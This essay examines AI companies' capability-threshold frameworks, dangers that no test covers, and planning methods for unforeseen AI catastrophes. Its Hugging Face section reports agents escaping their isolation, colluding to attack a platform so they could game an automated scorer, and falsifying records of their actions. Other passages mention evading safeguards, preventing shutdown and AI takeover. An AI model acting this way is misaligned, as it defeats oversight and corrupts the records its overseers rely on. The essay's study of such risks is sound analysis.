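Nobody knows how to test an AI model for gradual disempowerment before releasing it. Other dangers are easier to test for, and AI companies have built their safety frameworks around those. A company picks a danger, works out what abilities a model would need to make it likely, and promises extra safeguards once a model has them. That level of ability is called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024.

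### From a threat model to a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and wants to develop a new weapon with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. With only the AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that specialist from the weapon's design to its use.

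Each threshold is based on a threat model in which an attacker lacks something that AI could supply. At the lower threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, checks on users who need exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. At the higher threshold, it would extend these protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. It also recommends that the whole industry make models hard for even a well-funded group to steal or misuse, but does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

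Anthropic sometimes applies protections before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. It first used the protections for the lower threshold in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that threshold. In February 2026 it also had trouble ruling out a threshold for AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short, but wrote that this was becoming harder to establish and took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

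The other two companies use the same basic method. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model counts as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could open new ones. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum capability each would require.

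### The case for testing present models

A safety threshold applies when a model passes a certain test, whatever the date, so it would not have needed to change each time Kokotajlo revised his dates for AGI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as tripwires rather than forecasts, because they specify who will act and how without anyone having to predict when.

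OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold worked roughly as intended in 2026. The company first warned that its model Astra might be approaching the Critical level, then ran more tests. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as Critical, and the classification obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power, which a company would find hard to justify based on a story about 2030.

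Evidence from present models also gives people who disagree about the future something to discuss. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that it is critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Anyone who agrees with Barnett and colleagues that plausible risks already have precedents in existing systems will see little need to look beyond this evidence.

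Thresholds set before there is much evidence can also turn out to be wrong. In 2023 Anthropic set one for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, partly to have some limit in place while it learned more. A year later it decided that the abilities it had described did not require its higher standard of protection, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing.

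### Dangers that no test looks for

The weakness of this approach is that a company has to name a danger before it can test for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. These rules exclude any danger that nobody can yet measure, however serious it is.

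*Our updated Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI introduced research categories to keep up with emerging capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) says these include a model's ability to conceal what it can do, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown. OpenAI studies these abilities but has not set High and Critical thresholds for them.

Two companies with similar models also reached opposite conclusions about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025, though it can still address persuasion through other policies, and Fortune (2025) reported objections from critics. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

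Two sets of public rules now supplement the companies' own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices, which are still based on the *Preparedness Framework*, meet both.

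| Document | Dangers it names | Provision for other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | The named dangers are a minimum. Anthropic must publish its criteria for choosing which threat models to assess. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Research categories without thresholds |
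| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | A broader search for risks, and periodic revision |
| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Companies must look for further systemic risks and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
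| SB 53 | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by AI without meaningful human oversight, AI that evades control | None in its definition of catastrophic risk |

The EU code goes furthest, because a company that follows it has to search for new risks as well as test for known ones. SB 53 has the narrowest scope. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of one of the three kinds in the table. If someone used AI to invent a devastating weapon that was not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and a person controlled every step, the definition would probably not apply. A closed list does have a legal advantage, because a company can know in advance what the state may punish it for.

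Anthropic recognised part of the problem in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Its staff now have to use all the available evidence to argue how dangerous a model is, and the company publishes the argument in a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders can then point out what the report omits, but only if they have thought of it themselves.

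Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a better safeguard against unknown dangers than thresholds tied to particular weapons. The company reasons that AI able to do the work of top research teams could cause the listed threats "and more" to develop very quickly. This is close to a structural argument, since the company is treating faster invention as dangerous whatever people or machines invent. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years' progress in one would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. However, the threshold is hard to apply. Anthropic revised the definition in both April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

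### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began to communicate with one another, though the company had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

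OpenAI's list covered part of what happened in July, since cybersecurity was a Tracked Category and the test was measuring hacking ability. But that category covers what a model can do when asked, and the agents attacked a target nobody had given them. OpenAI had listed the evasion of safeguards only as a research category, with no threshold that could have triggered stronger protection. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but it concerns sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe, and the July attack was far less serious. Neither company has a threshold for large numbers of agents working together.

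SB 53 may come closer. Its definition of a reportable incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI was running a test, but it was testing for hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could easily disagree about whether the risk was materially higher.

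Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had studied the risk of AI takeover for years, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating: the number of agents, how much they communicated, their goals, their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and their efforts to falsify records of their actions. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, which would make the episode an extreme case of reward hacking, an already familiar problem.

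The break-in was foreseeable by MacIntyre's test. Karnofsky had written an essay about vast numbers of AI copies cooperating against people, and AIs conspire with each other in the scenario *AI 2027*, but nobody had turned this danger into a threshold. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August and can now add what it learned, but the next surprise may be one that nobody has described.

### Keeping some probability in reserve

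Someone who estimates risks has to decide how to adjust their probabilities when they think of a new possibility. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called "reverse Bayesianism", which reduces the probability of each old possibility by the same proportion to make room for the new one. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, where evidence rules out a possibility and its probability is redistributed among the others. In both cases, the ratios between the other possibilities stay the same.

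Suppose that in early 2026 an analyst expects a serious AI cyberattack. She assigns a 60 percent chance to criminals using a model and a 40 percent chance to an AI agent acting alone. Then she thinks of a third possibility, a large group of agents acting together, and gives it 20 percent. She has to divide the remaining 80 percent between the first two in the same ratio of three to two, so they fall to 48 and 32 percent. If she later learns that no group was involved, ordinary updating takes her back to 60 and 40.

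The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson accept that this is often sensible but deny that rationality always requires it. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, going into your best friend's house. You suspect an affair, which you think more likely than an ordinary friendship. Then someone suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This new possibility gives the lie an innocent explanation, so you lower the probability of an affair relative to that of a friendship, changing the ratio between the two old possibilities.

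The same could happen to the analyst. Once she takes seriously the idea that agents might band together without permission, she may also think a lone agent more likely to misbehave, and should then raise its share of the probability relative to the criminals'. Steele and Stefánsson also point out that a new idea may divide old possibilities more finely instead of adding another. In their example, a filmgoer wonders whether a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. He then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. He expects the cinema's owner to choose something easy, and he associates easy language with thrillers, so he now considers a thriller more likely than before, although he has learned nothing new about the cinema.

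Karni and Vierø's rule also doesn't determine how much probability the analyst should give a new possibility, or how much she should set aside before she has thought of it. She could reserve a share for "something else" and draw on it when a new possibility appears. If she had given 48 percent to criminals, 32 to a lone agent and 20 to the reserve, she could move 12 of the 20 to a group of agents and keep 8 for possibilities she still hasn't thought of.

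Forecasters can use past records to estimate how large a reserve to keep for unlisted dangers. The US Army's STAR21 forecasts covered only about 54 percent of the developments that reviewers later considered most important, so a forecaster who expects to do no better should expect to miss nearly half of the important developments. Another method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind from the share of past events that were the only one of their kind. If 6 of the 40 incidents in a database are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15 percent. This estimate holds only if future incidents come from the same source as past ones. AI systems change every few months, so it is probably too low.

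A reserve also doesn't measure how bad the surprise would be. A 15 percent chance of something new might mean a minor embarrassment or the end of civilisation, and these justify very different spending.

### Stories for insurers

One way to shrink the reserve is to think of more possibilities in advance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this routine. The proposal is modeled on an exercise in which the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has ever happened, but the details are precise enough for an insurer to work out which customers would claim and for how much.

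For AI, an agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how often such an event might happen and what it would cost. The agency would combine their figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publish the story and the result, and write another story. Each story should include at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster, so that it also suggests a remedy.

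The formal model divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that God alone knows. Losses from each type k develop over time as

Xₖ(t) = αₖt + σₖw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Here αₖt is a steady trend, σₖw(t) is small random variation, N is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Carpenter and colleagues set the gradual part aside and focus on the sudden losses. If catastrophes of type k arrive at a rate of λₖ a year and cost ξₖ on average, the expected loss is λₖξₖ a year. Total risk is the sum over all three classes, but the agency can estimate only the observed and imagined ones.

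They then compare the agency with an analyst who never writes scenarios, and who has a probability πₖ of thinking of each danger anyway. On average the analyst's estimate is off by

(π₁ − 1)λ₁ξ₁ + (π₂ − 1)λ₂ξ₂ + …

Since each π is below 1, every term is negative and the analyst underestimates the risk. Suppose an attack would happen once in 50 years and cost $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it leaves out, on average, $1.5 billion of that yearly loss.

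Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero and that the analyst cannot make a better estimate than the agency. These assumptions almost guarantee their result that speculation wins. The procedure does not correct the underwriters if they are all wrong in the same direction. For example, a separate team working from the same casualty rate would hardly have improved the British forecast of 600,000 air-raid deaths.

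Keeping writers and underwriters apart should help more against wild stories. A vivid account of the end of the world could push the estimated risk high enough for a regulator to ban a technology. Underwriters who didn't help write the story are freer to give it a very low probability, though the professional forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied also judged a detailed story too likely. Stories can also overlap, and the model adds up losses as if the events were distinct, so two versions of the same attack would count twice.

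The exercise is probably more valuable for the range of dangers it covers than for its totals. If the planners of 1937 had asked someone to describe the day after a raid in detail, they might have noticed that the survivors would need somewhere to sleep. Carpenter and colleagues expect the gains to be largest in the early rounds, before other people think of the same dangers. They recommend continuing as long as the next story is worth the effort, which could be indefinitely if AI keeps creating new dangers.

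They draw only a modest conclusion about events that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves one danger out of the unknown class, but nobody knows how many remain, and the remainder is an assumed input to the model. They warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate how many dangers are still unknown. A misaligned AI could also read the published scenarios and choose a harm that nobody had written about. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for forecasters to learn from each other.

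### Asking what a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues start planning from the response instead of the danger. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not allow for a disease, such as COVID-19, that people without symptoms could spread. The British method also leaves out risks that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years, and nobody can estimate that likelihood for a new kind of AI disaster. Governments may find it easier to decide what actions many different crises would require. For example, officials could ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers today, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power it would have to shut the computers down.

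The first of the method's three steps is to collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, without trying to pick the most likely. The pilot used four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, Mengesha and colleagues chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This guards against the kind of bias found in an American planning exercise, where 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

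The second step is to list what a government might do, as pairs of an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters then judge whether each of these capabilities applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

In the last step, the government applies a rule that reflects its priorities. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm. Another might count only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, or prepare only for the worst scenarios. The same ratings work with every rule, so a government that changes its policy does not have to redo them.

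In this small pilot, the team's own members rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Bringing institutions into action and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under every rule except the one that counted only decisive measures. Under that rule, bringing institutions into action counted as decisive in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing systems already in use. If the pattern holds in a larger study, a government could begin with coordination before its members agree on which danger is most likely.

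Governments would struggle to improvise, since 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could put together at short notice was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing agencies could do part of the work.

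For some loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If a government had a 90 percent chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, it would have only about a 28 percent chance of having all 12 ready (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Partial preparation may therefore be worth much less than it appears, though the raters may have called too many capabilities indispensable.

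This kind of planning can help with an unlisted danger if the response it needs is already on the list. An official with the authority and means to cut off a group of rogue agents could do so whatever the agents' motive. But the planners chose four familiar classes of threat and preferred scenarios with a clear beginning, which leaves little room for slow changes like gradual disempowerment. In one scenario, about a race to build AGI, none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list has a gap there or the problem does not call for an emergency response. They also decline to say when a government should start paying for a capability.

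### Recovering from surprise

In *On Flexibility* (2011), the Israeli officer Meir Finkel advises armies not to rely on prediction at all. He argues that they cannot count on foreseeing an enemy's new weapons and methods, and that the outcome of a war often depends on how quickly an army recovers from them. He recommends a doctrine that doesn't rely on a single way of fighting, a varied mix of units and equipment that soldiers can adapt, commanders who are used to changing their minds, and a fast way to spread lessons from the front.

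One of his examples comes from the air war over Germany. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes and left the defences almost blind. The raids killed more than 30,000 people. But within weeks German fighter pilots were hunting the bombers by eye above the burning cities, and within months they had a new airborne radar that the foil did not affect. On the night of 30 March 1944 the British lost 95 of the 795 bombers they sent to Nuremberg. The German air force had not predicted the foil, but it had other aircraft, other tactics and engineers who could change its equipment.

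Israeli tank crews recovered faster still in October 1973. Egyptian infantry with guided missiles destroyed many of their tanks in the first days of the war. The crews learned to watch for launches, keep moving and call in artillery against the men guiding the missiles, and Israeli forces crossed the Suez Canal on the night of 15 October.

Finkel's advice applies to much of AI safety. A company that uses several different safeguards, keeps good records and can quickly withdraw a model is better prepared for an unlisted danger than one that relies on a single test. OpenAI recovered in this way after the Hugging Face attack by investigating, letting METR's team study more than a thousand transcripts, and starting to revise its rules. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on its AI systems and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, which might reveal problems nobody had thought to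 test for.

But an army usually knows when it has been surprised, while people overseeing AI systems may not. Cotra points out that the agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from human investigators, whereas future groups of agents might hide better. People can't recover from a failure they haven't noticed, and if an AI system has tampered with the records, those who rely on them may learn the wrong lesson.

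The other limit is that recovery takes time and resources. In one of Finkel's own examples, France in 1940, French troops fought noticeably better in June than in May, having learned to hold villages and woods as separate strongpoints, but by then the army had lost many of its best divisions. The German air force had eight months to recover between Hamburg and Nuremberg because no single raid could end the war.

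Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would allow no such interval. Even if they are wrong about most failures, a good record of recovery can be misleading, because past recoveries do not reduce the harm from a later failure. Suppose people have a 95 percent chance of recovering from each surprise that AI brings. The chance that they recover from all of the first ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one that they cannot undo.
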